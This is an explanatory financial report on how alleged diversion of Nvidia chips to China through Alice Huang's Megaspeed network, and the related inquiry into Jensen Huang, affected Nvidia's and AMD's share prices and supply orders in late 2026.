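# Market effects of the Alice Huang chip diversion scandal on Nvidia and AMD

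## The allegations and how Nvidia and AMD get and sell their chips

Nvidia and AMD are American companies that design AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia sells far more of them. Its shares fell sharply in late October and November 2026 after news reports about its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. The two are not related. The US government reportedly suspects her of working for Chinese intelligence. According to some of the reports, companies connected to her moved Nvidia chips that US law bars from sale in China into the country. China denies the spying allegation, and Nvidia says it followed the rules.

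Some news outlets went further and argued that Nvidia would lose orders, or cut the orders it places, and that AMD would pick up the business. Judging that claim requires knowing how much business was at stake and how an accelerator gets from a design to a paying customer.

Since October 2022, US export controls have required a licence to supply China with Nvidia's strongest chips, which for most of that time meant that Nvidia could not sell them there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes two ways Chinese companies could get round this. One is remote access, in which a company outside China buys the chips, keeps them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, and rents their computing power to Chinese users. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.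 The other is diversion, or smuggling, which means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country that the rules bar. Much of the confusion about the sums below comes from mixing up the two.

### Alice Huang and her companies

Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le, worked in finance before entering the chip business. According to Associated Press' *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026), she worked at HSBC's private bank in Hong Kong and at CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, and held senior posts at a Shanghai investment firm from around 2015. In 2023 she became a director and the controlling shareholder of Megaspeed International, in Singapore.

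Megaspeed buys servers full of Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres across South-East Asia and rents out the computing power. Companies that mainly do this are called neoclouds, and CoreWeave is the best-known American one. Megaspeed started in 2015 as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video-game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. By the end of that year it was an official Nvidia cloud partner.

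Accounts differ on when Huang left Megaspeed. Filings show that by November 2023 she was off the board and Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman, held her shares. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when the shares it writes about fall), quoted a Megaspeed employee who said she was "actually still our boss". Culper had an interest in quoting that remark, but Scribner (2026) notes in *What we know about the mystery woman* that employees told the Wall Street Journal much the same thing.

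Shanghai Century Litong, the Chinese counterpart, rents out servers inside China. In 2023 it became a "preferred cloud partner" of Nvidia, which gave it priority access to chips. Corporate records connect it to Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, and to her husband, Kang Wei, according to Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). A manufacturer, Lettall Electronic, has formally owned the company since mid-2024. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang or either relative, and Century Litong did not respond.

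The allegation that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset is separate from the chip allegations and remains unsettled. The New York Times reported in October that US authorities had concluded she was one. Reuters could not verify this for its profile of her, published in The Business Times as *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless. In November the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026). Singapore's government said it was investigating Megaspeed but had not investigated her.

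### The reported totals

The largest allegation about chips came on 10 November 2026, in *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, by the technology news site The Information. It reported that a rapport between the two, dating back to at least 2023, had helped the shipment of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to a Reuters summary, *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026), Alice Huang, her husband and her sister built a network of companies across China and Singapore to acquire the chips, and she used her ties to Nvidia to get supplies when orders stalled. The Information reported that about 240,000 chips went into China this way, made up of H100s, H200s and some A100s, and that some of them ended up serving Alibaba, Tencent and smaller Chinese AI labs. The A100 dates from 2020, the H100 is its successor, and the H200 is an H100 with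 more and faster memory.

Reuters could not verify any of this, and Grunewald attributes the $7.5 billion figure to two people who know Alice Huang. Tencent says it has never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since Washington began allowing those sales in December 2025. The alleged 240,000 would be about six times that number.

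An older total covers Megaspeed alone. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, in servers worth at least $4.6 billion. (Scribner cites another Bloomberg figure, more than $4.8 billion.) Adding this total to the $7.5 billion would be a mistake, because The Information's network reportedly includes Megaspeed. Chips that Megaspeed bought and then shipped to China would appear in both totals, while chips that stayed in Malaysia and that Alibaba used remotely should appear only in the older one. Grunewald, who compares the two figures, could not tell how far they overlap.

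On 1 December, Reuters published a third, larger figure, $13.3 billion, from Megaspeed's internal records. It is the total of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the total includes equipment orders, but also refundable deposits, loans, amendments to earlier contracts and data centre leases, so the same money can be counted more than once. Reuters also could not establish which deals went through, which makes the figure close to useless as a measure of what Nvidia sold. Reuters found nothing in the records about hardware reaching China.

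When two congressional committees questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December, he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much revenue those sales brought in, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

### What is alleged, admitted and denied

Only a few facts are undisputed. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer. Jensen Huang has acknowledged to the company a personal relationship with Alice Huang, which led the board to open an inquiry. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that in early December, Jensen Huang accepted before the Senate that people smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China.

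The remaining claims are allegations: that she worked for Chinese intelligence, that her companies diverted chips, and that her closeness to Nvidia got her scarce supplies. Another article, The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*, cites three people with direct knowledge who said the business started earlier and that Nvidia's own sales team had introduced Alibaba to her in 2022, some months before the controls took effect. Alibaba denies that its Singapore subsidiary ever diverted chips in breach of US rules.

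Megaspeed denies all wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). On 12 November 2026 it said it had also hired an American law firm to take a census of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

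The wording of Nvidia's denials has changed. On 29 October, the day of the first New York Times report, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). In November the company said that investigators had "debunked" the diversion claims the year before. By 1 December its statement was "Our policy is to comply with export control restrictions", according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Two days later, Huang told the Senate he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

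These later statements describe Nvidia's intentions and beliefs but don't establish where the chips went. Nvidia may well have thought it was following the rules while a customer it had checked was sending chips to China. The main dispute is therefore over what the company knew. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia.

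The count is also less certain than Huang's October remark suggested. Grunewald writes that when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but did not give a number. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. None of this proves smuggling, and Grunewald calls the evidence for it weaker than the evidence for remote access.

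Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterward, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both claims can be true, because most Nvidia chips pass through other firms and can still reach a company after Nvidia stops selling to it.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design their accelerators but do not own the factories that make them. Both mainly use Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning a company that makes chips for others. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, which takes months, and then cuts the disc into individual pieces called dies.

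To be useful for AI, a processor die needs very fast memory right next to it. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), processor dies and stacks of memory sit side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring, which is mounted on a base that connects them to the rest of the machine. The memory comes from other manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, does part of the packaging. CoWoS is a main bottleneck for AI chips, so spare foundry capacity does not help a designer without a packaging slot.

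Next, a server maker builds the packaged accelerators, often eight at a time, into a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The buyer, usually a cloud company, an AI lab or a neocloud, puts the server in a data centre and either uses it or rents it out.

Megaspeed's records illustrate the last few steps. Its Malaysian subsidiary recorded an order for 2,362 servers with H100 chips, at $578 million, from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023. At the other end, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary appears as a customer for computing power, with one refundable deposit of $2.12 billion. In a chain like that, Nvidia's own customer may be the server maker, and the user of the chips is two or three companies further on. (Nvidia now says that it does not plan to sell to Aivres.)

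News stories tend to call all orders along this chain "Nvidia's orders", whether they are customer orders or supplier orders. Cloud companies, AI labs and server makers place customer orders with Nvidia or AMD, which in turn place supplier orders with firms such as TSMC and ASE. Because manufacturing is slow, Nvidia and AMD have to commit to supplier orders well before they deliver any chips, based on forecasts of customer demand. If Nvidia cuts its supplier orders, it may be because customers are leaving, the forecast was too high, or a newer product is replacing an older one.

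### Competing for buyers and for TSMC

Nvidia and AMD compete for the same buyers, since the big cloud companies and AI labs can in principle use either firm's accelerators. They also compete for TSMC's capacity, both on its most advanced production lines and in CoWoS packaging. This competition for capacity limits what AMD could gain from a scandal at Nvidia. If a large customer wanted to move its business to AMD but Nvidia had already booked the packaging lines, AMD would be unable to supply the chips.

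AMD could use TSMC capacity that Nvidia gave up only if it suited the generation of manufacturing process AMD's chips are designed for. Each TSMC production line is set up for a particular generation, and engineers have to redesign a chip to move it to another.

A custom chip, or ASIC, is designed for a single customer's needs. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known examples for AI. The customer often gets design help from a specialist such as Broadcom, MediaTek, Alchip or GUC, and TSMC usually manufactures the chip. So custom chips compete with Nvidia's and AMD's chips for the same production and packaging lines. They also give the largest buyers an alternative to both companies, which is one reason that sales Nvidia loses won't necessarily go to AMD.

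### How large the lost sales could be

Suppose The Information's total is right, and suppose every one of those sales is gone for good. How much would Nvidia lose?

On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. The $7.5 billion, which covers about three years, equals 6.5% of that. Spread evenly over twelve quarters, it is $625 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. The percentage was higher at the time because Nvidia was a much smaller company in 2023, but a share price reflects expected future sales, so the company's current size is the right comparison.

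Even half a per cent probably overstates Nvidia's loss. Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 chips gives about $31,000 a chip. The Aivres order came to about $245,000 a server, which is also about $31,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. The match suggests that The Information's figure is what buyers paid for complete servers, and some of that money would have gone to server makers. This is a rough inference from one order.

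Now compare the fall in the shares. Nvidia lost about $430 billion of market value (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) over two trading sessions in November. That is 57 times everything the network reportedly bought in three years. And if Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed in 2025, part of this revenue had disappeared long before anyone outside the government was reading about Alice Huang. Lost sales to this network alone cannot explain a fall of that size. Whatever part of it the scandal caused must have come through other channels, and there are four plausible ones:

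- Loss of leadership. Jensen Huang has run Nvidia for more than three decades, and dozens of executives report directly to him. Investors could reasonably fear that the company would do worse without him.
- Legal penalties. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, so if all $7.5 billion broke the rules and Nvidia were liable for all of it, the ceiling would be about $15 billion. That is a lot of money and still under 4% of the $430 billion. The government can also take away a company's right to export, which would be far worse for Nvidia than any fine.
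- Tighter export rules. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Rules that closed off that whole trade would cost Nvidia much more than one network's custom. They would apply to AMD too.
- Lost trust among buyers. Customers with no connection to China might decide to depend less on Nvidia. Of the four, this is the channel that would help AMD most directly, provided AMD could get the chips made.

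### Dates

All of these fall in 2026.

- 29 October: The New York Times reports that US authorities believe Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset.
- 8 November: Nvidia's board opens an inquiry into Jensen Huang.
- 12 November: Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive.
- 17 November: Nvidia publishes its quarterly results.
- 23 November: Jensen Huang returns as chief executive, and Washington puts Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.
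- 1 and 3 December: Jensen Huang makes statements to Congress, first to House committees in private and then to the Senate Banking Committee in public.

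## The first falls in Nvidia's shares, 29 October to 11 November

Nvidia's shares had been falling for about three weeks when the New York Times first reported on Alice Huang, on 29 October. They dropped again a week later, along with nearly every other AI share, after the US midterm elections. 9 and 10 November were the only days on which Nvidia fell while its main competitors rose. Published figures for the loss range from $400 billion to $1.8 trillion, mostly because their starting dates differ.

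### The October sell-off

The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia faces $470 billion two-day wipeout, $1.7 trillion in market cap erased* gives Reuters figures for the longest period. Nvidia's shares reached a record close of around $243 in early October, valuing the company at $5.78 trillion. They slipped by about 20% along with the broader market before the scandal broke, and by 10 November they were down 32% from the record over 24 trading days.

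The first-stage fall of 20% from $5.78 trillion was a loss of about $1.16 trillion. The full 32% fall was a loss of $1.85 trillion, so about $0.7 trillion was lost in the second stage. On these figures, more than three-fifths of the loss came before the scandal.

Closing prices support the general picture but not the details. In mid-October Google Finance listed 24.10 billion Nvidia shares and a 52-week high of $243.37. A market value of $5.78 trillion is about $240 a share, so $243.37 was probably the highest price during trading and the record close was a little lower.

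The bigger problem is the date on which the scandal "broke". A 20% fall from $240 is $192, and Nvidia was nowhere near that on 28 October, the day before the first report. CurrencyBeacon's *NVDAX Historical USD Price* tracks a crypto token that follows Nvidia's share price, and the token ended that day at $214.40, only 11% below the record. (It trades around the clock, so its daily close can differ slightly from the stock exchange's.)

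On 6 November, the last trading day before Nvidia's board opened its inquiry, the shares closed at about $186.65, 22% below their record. This price is calculated from the 9 November close of $178.67, reported in *NVIDIA Falls 4% as Board Probe of Jensen Huang Weighs on Shares* (Moadel, 2026), and that day's fall of 4.27%. Reuters' 20% figure therefore seems to cover the fall to about 6 November, so the period "before the scandal" would include the first week of coverage of Alice Huang.

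The October decline was also less gradual than Reuters made it sound. The price was down to $217.39 by the afternoon of 15 October, about six sessions after the record, and the token was at $218.55 on 27 October. So most of the October loss came in little more than a week, and the shares then moved sideways until the end of the month.

### Why Axios counts $1 trillion

The Axios article *Nvidia sinks after report implicates CEO Jensen Huang in 2nd affair* (Mills and Bomey, 2026) counted from the first New York Times report and put the loss since 29 October at about $1 trillion.

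The arithmetic holds up. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) gives a close of $166.19 on 12 November after a 4.34% fall, which means that the shares closed at about $173.73 on 11 November. That is $40.67 below the token's price on 28 October. Multiplied by 24.10 billion shares, it comes to $980 billion. (The shares fell again after hours on 11 November, but that loss is not in the total.)

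Splitting the whole period into stages shows where Reuters and Axios part ways:

| Period | Share price | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|
| Record close to 28 October | $240 to $214 | −$0.61 trillion |
| 28 to 30 October | $214 to $206 | −$0.20 trillion |
| 30 October to 6 November | $206 to $187 | −$0.47 trillion |
| 6 to 10 November | $187 to $169 | −$0.43 trillion |
| 10 to 11 November | $169 to $174 | +$0.12 trillion |

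Axios's total covers the whole fall after 28 October, while Reuters' second stage covers roughly the fall from 6 to 10 November. The $0.67 trillion in market value that Nvidia lost between 28 October and 6 November is in dispute, and most of it looks unrelated to Alice Huang.

Nvidia fell by about 4% in total over the two days after the first report. It lost about 2% on 30 October, but that fall is hard to attribute to the scandal because Nvidia did much better than the rest of the industry that day. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, was down more than 7% at one point and Intel was down 28%, according to a headline linked from *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026), a market report by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

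The following week's fall had a clear, separate cause. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5%, led by chip shares, as investors worried about what the Democrats' midterm victories would mean for AI regulation and new data centres (Compton, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, 2026). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a wipeout in shares tied to data-centre construction. The semiconductor index closed 11.48% lower and AMD 13.53% lower (EconoTimes, *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain*, 2026).

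Fifteen minutes after the opening that day, Nvidia was down 3.96%, compared with 5.68% for the index and 10.23% for AMD, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块遭遇重挫 费城半导体指数跌超5% AMD、闪迪跌逾10%* (2026). Jensen Huang's fortune, which moves with Nvidia's share price, gives a rough idea of how the shares did over the rest of the week. It fell from just over $171 billion early in the week to $150.9 billion by Thursday 5 November, according to Pringle's *Jensen Huang's net worth dropped $21 billion in AI rout* (2026). That 12% fall is close to what the index lost on the Thursday alone.

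So almost all of the $0.67 trillion was part of the wider sell-off. The spying reports could still have contributed to that sell-off by making investors fear tighter export controls on every chip company, and comparing Nvidia with other chip companies would not reveal this. But Compton and Pringle both attribute the sell-off to the election.

### How abnormal returns separate the causes

The usual way to isolate the effect of company news is to calculate an abnormal return, which is the share's move minus the move of a comparable index on the same day. If Nvidia and the index both fall 4%, the abnormal return is zero and there is no Nvidia-specific move to explain. If the index instead rises 7%, the abnormal return is −11 percentage points, even though Nvidia's shareholders lose the same amount.

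The estimated abnormal return depends on the index used for comparison. A semiconductor index reflects conditions across the chip industry, but it includes Nvidia's competitors. When investors sell Nvidia to buy AMD, AMD's gain raises the index, and the abnormal return overstates the damage to Nvidia. Nvidia's own fall lowers the index, which has the opposite effect. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, a 6.8% rise in the index would mean a rise of about 8% for the other members. The S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, largely avoids the AMD problem. But chip shares usually swing much more than the S&P 500, and they were recovering from a crash at the time.

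The table below uses both. Its "chip shares" row shows the Philadelphia index for 9 November and a plain average of AMD, TSMC, ASE and the memory makers Micron and SanDisk for the next two days.

| | 9 November | 10 November | 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −4.3% | −5.5% | +2.9% |
| AMD | about +13% | +1.3% | +7.3% |
| S&P 500 | +2.3% | −0.4% | +1.3% |
| Chip shares | +6.8% | +0.5% | +8.8% |
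| Nvidia's abnormal return against the S&P 500 (points) | −6.6 | −5.1 | +1.6 |
| Nvidia's abnormal return against chip shares (points) | −11.1 | −6.0 | −5.9 |

The companies' share price moves for 10 and 11 November come from two closing lists on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *周二热门美股、中概股收盘一览* (2026) and *周三热门美股、中概股收盘一览* (2026). The S&P 500's moves are calculated from the index levels given by Xinhua, 中金在线's *全球市场* (2026) and 东方财富网's *全球市场* (2026).

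The figure for the semiconductor index's close on 9 November comes from a weaker source, *AMD's Double-Digit Gain Absorbed Nvidia's Semiconductor Shock*, published by The Culled Criterion, a site that produces its articles with AI assistance. The figure is plausible because the index was already up 6.4% late that morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块强势反弹* (2026). The Culled Criterion's figure of 13% for AMD's gain is also consistent with AMD's share prices. AMD closed at $534.06 on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026), and working back from that price gives a close of about $508 on 9 November. Before the market opened on 9 November, AMD was up 4% at $464.96, which implies a previous close of about $447. The rise from $447 to $508 is between 13% and 14%.

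### Monday 9 November

Over the weekend, Jensen Huang told employees about an affair, and the board announced its inquiry. Nvidia fell 4.3% on Monday, while nearly all the stocks around it rose.

Part of the gap between Nvidia and AMD is unrelated to the scandal, because AMD was still recovering from a crash on 5 November. 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026) puts its gain over the five sessions from 6 to 12 November at 44%, which implies that it closed near $470 just before the crash. About 5 points of Monday's 13% gain brought AMD back to that level, and the other 8 or so took it higher than it had been before the election.

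Nvidia had fallen about 9% the week before, so it too had room to recover, but it fell further. Even if it would normally have moved only 0.7% for every 1% move in the semiconductor index, roughly the ratio in the first minutes of 5 November, it should have gained almost 5% on the Monday. Its abnormal return would still be about −9 percentage points, the clearest evidence of a scandal effect in the period.

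### Tuesday 10 and Wednesday 11 November

On Tuesday The Information published its report about chip shipments to China, and Nvidia's independent directors hired a law firm to lead the inquiry. The shares fell more than 6% during trading, touched a six-month low of $165.89 and closed at about $168.90. Microsoft was briefly worth more than Nvidia.

Higher-than-expected inflation also unsettled investors that day, but it can't account for much of Nvidia's 5.5% fall. 中新经纬's *美股收盘* (2026) reports that core consumer prices, which leave out food and energy, rose 0.3% in October against a forecast of 0.2%, and attributes the decline in the main share indexes partly to this. But the S&P 500 lost only 0.4%, while AMD rose 1.3% and Broadcom nearly 4%.

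Wednesday's move is harder to interpret. Nvidia rose 2.9%, more than the S&P 500 but far less than other chip shares. Micron and SanDisk rose 12% and 14%, which raised the chip average. Excluding them reduces Nvidia's shortfall for the day from 5.9 points to about 3 but increases Tuesday's from 6.0 to 7.7. The two-day shortfall is about 12 points with them and 11 without.

Broadcom, the custom-chip specialist, gained between 17% and 18% over the three sessions to 11 November, while AMD gained about 23% and Nvidia lost 7%. Broadcom was up 8.6% late on Monday morning, and its gain over the four sessions to 12 November was 24%, according to 财联社. The three-session figure is calculated by taking out the 5.54% gain on the last day.

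The scandal's estimated cost to Nvidia's market value depends on the comparison used. The company's value fell by $0.31 trillion between the close on 6 November and the close on 11 November. It would have ended that period about $0.46 trillion higher if it had kept pace with the S&P 500, and about $1.06 trillion higher if it had kept pace with the chip shares in the table.

The upper figure is almost certainly too high, since some of the money that left Nvidia went into AMD and Broadcom and raised the benchmark. The lower figure is probably too low, because it treats Nvidia as an average large company in a week when chip shares were rebounding strongly. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so a large part of the cost was a recovery that Nvidia missed, which none of the published totals count. The upper figure is close to Axios's $1 trillion only by coincidence, because Axios's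 figure includes the election rout and leaves out the missed recovery.

### Why the two-day loss is $400 billion in some reports and $470 billion in others

Between the closes on 6 and 10 November, Nvidia lost about $17.77 a share, or $428 billion. During Tuesday's trading, when the shares were below their closing price, Reuters reported that Nvidia was "on track" to lose more than $470 billion. A loss of $470 billion corresponds to a share price of about $167. At the day's low of $165.89, the loss would have been $500 billion.

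International Business Times' *5 Companies Most Affected by Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) gives "roughly $400 billion" and cites the closing moves of 4.27% and about 5.5%, so its figure appears to be the closing figure rounded down. The difference between Tuesday's close and the low may also explain why The Jerusalem Post puts the total loss since October at $1.7 trillion in its headline and $1.8 trillion in its text. Measured from $5.78 trillion, the loss was $1.71 trillion at the close and $1.78 trillion at the low.

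### How analysts read the fall

Bank of America's analysts told clients not to equate the allegations with "proven business damage". They thought it was still unclear whether the trouble would stay within Nvidia or lead to restrictions across the AI industry. The prices of 9 and 10 November suggest that investors expected it to stay within Nvidia. AMD sells similar chips under the same export controls, so investors who mainly feared tighter rules would have had little reason to pay 13% more for its shares. The analysts' caution about business damage was reasonable, because nobody had yet reported a customer cancelling an order. But share prices also reflect the chance of future damage, so the lack of evidence did not make the fall in Nvidia's shares irrational.

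Fortune's headline on Pringle's article said that the affair was "capping gains" for Nvidia's shares. The phrase came from Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote that Asian shares had rallied on the Monday morning, although concern about the inquiry was limiting the rise. His remark did not hold for chip shares in general, as the semiconductor index rose 6.8% within hours. Fortune's narrower claim was more accurate, because Nvidia did not join the rally until Wednesday and then gained only a fraction as much.

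Others focused on whether Jensen Huang would keep his job. *NVIDIA Falls 5% as Board Probes Jensen Huang's Ties* (Moadel, 2026) quotes Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives calling him "not replaceable". Ives expected the inquiry to weigh on the shares until it ended. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale, put the odds of Huang staying at 50-50. Fear of losing Huang fits the pattern of 9 and 10 November well, since his departure would hurt Nvidia and could help AMD. Fear of legal penalties or of customers leaving also fits well, and these three days of prices aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations.

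A more sceptical group asked whether Nvidia had propped up its sales by ignoring the export controls, according to Information Age's *What could the Nvidia scandal really cost?* (2026). The article warns that sales could "grind to a halt" if Nvidia had to guarantee that no chips reached China. That is possible in principle, because so many of its chips pass through other companies, but no such requirement was in force in early November.

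Investors' loss of faith in AI spending, rather than the scandal, may explain much of Nvidia's fall over the five weeks as a whole, but it does not explain the trading on 9 and 10 November. Reuters described the allegations as adding to existing unease about whether the huge sums going into AI infrastructure would pay off. Nvidia lost $1.6 trillion in market value between its record and 11 November, about $1.3 trillion of it by the close on 6 November, though politics as well as doubts about returns lay behind the worst day. On 9 and 10 November, however, investors were buying AMD and Broadcom, which depend on the same spending by the same customers.

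### Other companies named as exposed

Apart from Nvidia, International Business Times named Megaspeed, Super Micro, SK Hynix and AMD as the companies most affected. It listed AMD as a winner, and AMD's shares rose. Megaspeed has no public share price.

SK Hynix supplies memory for Nvidia's accelerators, so a loss of Nvidia orders would hurt it. Its American-listed shares fell 3.5% on 10 November, but SanDisk also fell 3.0% and Micron 1.1% that day. The drop therefore looks more like part of a wider fall in memory companies' shares than a reaction to Nvidia.

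Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and regulators interested in where those servers end up could cause it trouble. Its shares are a poor measure of investors' concern about this, because any move in early November would also reflect the company's full-year revenue forecast, which it had raised days earlier, according to a headline linked from 每日经济新闻's *美股三大指数收盘涨跌不一，纳指收涨0.8%，费城半导体指数涨2.6%* (2026).

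Alibaba, which The Information named as a user of the diverted chips, lost 2.5% on Tuesday, the day of that report, and another 1.2% on Wednesday. Most of the popular Chinese shares in New York also fell on Tuesday, so the report can explain at most part of Alibaba's loss.

TSMC and ASE, which manufacture and package Nvidia's chips, are a better test because they would lose work if Nvidia sold fewer accelerators and nobody else made up the difference. TSMC's shares rose 2.0% on 10 November and 4.3% on 11 November, and ASE's rose 3.3% and 6.6% on the same days. Investors seem to have expected total AI chip production to hold up, whoever designed the chips.

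## The report that Nvidia would cut orders at TSMC and free capacity for AMD

Investors were buying TSMC and ASE shares, but on 11 November the Russian technology site 3DNews reported that unnamed supply-chain companies thought Nvidia might reduce its supplier orders. They thought a cut would hurt TSMC and ASE, and that the capacity Nvidia gave up could go to AMD and to four companies that help design custom chips: Broadcom, MediaTek, Alchip and GUC.

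TSMC had more demand than it could meet in mid-2026, so rivals would probably have taken any capacity Nvidia released. But the same shortage makes it hard to see why Nvidia would release any, and rivals would have needed more than packaging capacity to make more chips.

### Where the claim came from

Nearly the same story had appeared in China a day earlier. STAR Market Daily's *英伟达据悉有意放缓芯片订单* (2026), a three-sentence newspaper item, cites an unnamed report that cites supply-chain sources. The two stories probably share an origin, but the only evidence for that is how much they overlap.

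According to the Chinese version, Nvidia intended to slow its chip orders, whereas the companies in 3DNews's account only thought that it might. But the same Chinese sentence then refers to a higher risk of cuts, which is odd if Nvidia had already decided to make them. The item doesn't give the size or date of the cut or name a product. It adds that, according to people at custom-chip companies, their customers would take all the capacity TSMC could provide.

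The item went online at 10:58 a.m. on 10 November in China, when it was still Monday evening in New York. The Information didn't publish its $7.5 billion figure until Tuesday, so the sources were not reacting to that. They may have been reacting to the board's inquiry, the election sell-off, or something else.

### Who is cutting whose orders

The 3DNews claim is about Nvidia's supplier orders, but readers could easily take it to mean that customers were cutting their orders with Nvidia.

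The Chinese word 砍单 (cutting orders), like the English phrase "Nvidia order cuts", can mean either that Nvidia cuts the orders it places or that it loses orders from others. In STAR Market Daily's item, Nvidia cuts its orders at TSMC. A week later, the Taiwanese television news site 三立新聞網 used the same word for orders Nvidia would lose, in *【美股盤前】機構大砍AI支出預測！點名輝達首當其衝 聯發科TPU也中槍* (2026).

Nvidia can lose customer orders without cutting its own orders at TSMC, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if Nvidia lost a customer, it might sell the chips to the next buyer in the queue and leave its TSMC orders unchanged. Lost customers would show up as lower revenue or guidance (Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter), while a cut in supplier orders could affect TSMC months before Nvidia's sales changed.

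### From a scandal at Nvidia to more chips from AMD

Neither the claim nor its Chinese version explains how one thing would lead to the other. The full argument would have to run roughly like this:

1. The scandal lowers the sales Nvidia expects.
2. Nvidia books fewer wafers and packaging slots.
3. TSMC and ASE offer that capacity to other companies.
4. Those companies have finished designs, memory and substrates ready to use it.
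5. They ship more chips than they otherwise would have.

Losing the purchases attributed to Alice Huang's network would probably not have lowered Nvidia's expected sales much. Spread over three years, they come to about 0.5% of its latest quarterly revenue, and Nvidia could probably have sold those chips to someone else. In July, *台積電AI晶片訂單滿到吞不下 外溢效應持續擴大* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reported that demand had outgrown what TSMC could supply, with the tightest limits on its 4- and 3-nanometre production lines and CoWoS packaging. Monica Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) described Nvidia itself as still short of chips.

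Nvidia had a queue of buyers and would need fewer wafers only after losing all of them. The queue may have shortened after July, particularly after the election sell-off. The argument holds only if Nvidia has too many chips while AMD and the custom-chip companies have too few. That could happen if buyers turned against Nvidia in particular, but this is a much bigger assumption than that the scandal was bad for business.

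A better argument for lower bookings is that a change of leadership could reduce them even if Nvidia lost no customers. An executive at a Taiwanese supplier told Reuters that a new chief executive "may not be as aggressive as Jensen" in reserving manufacturing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Asian supply chain prepares for life after Huang* (2026). The executive feared that the supplier's expansion would slow as a result. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, credited Jensen Huang with committing the whole company to ambitious products, which let suppliers see strong orders well ahead. In May, Huang had said Nvidia planned to invest about $150 billion a year in Taiwan.

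The executive was worried about how quickly Nvidia would add capacity, and did not describe a cut to orders it had already placed. A more cautious successor might well have booked less capacity, but Huang's return on 23 November removed most of the reason for that worry.

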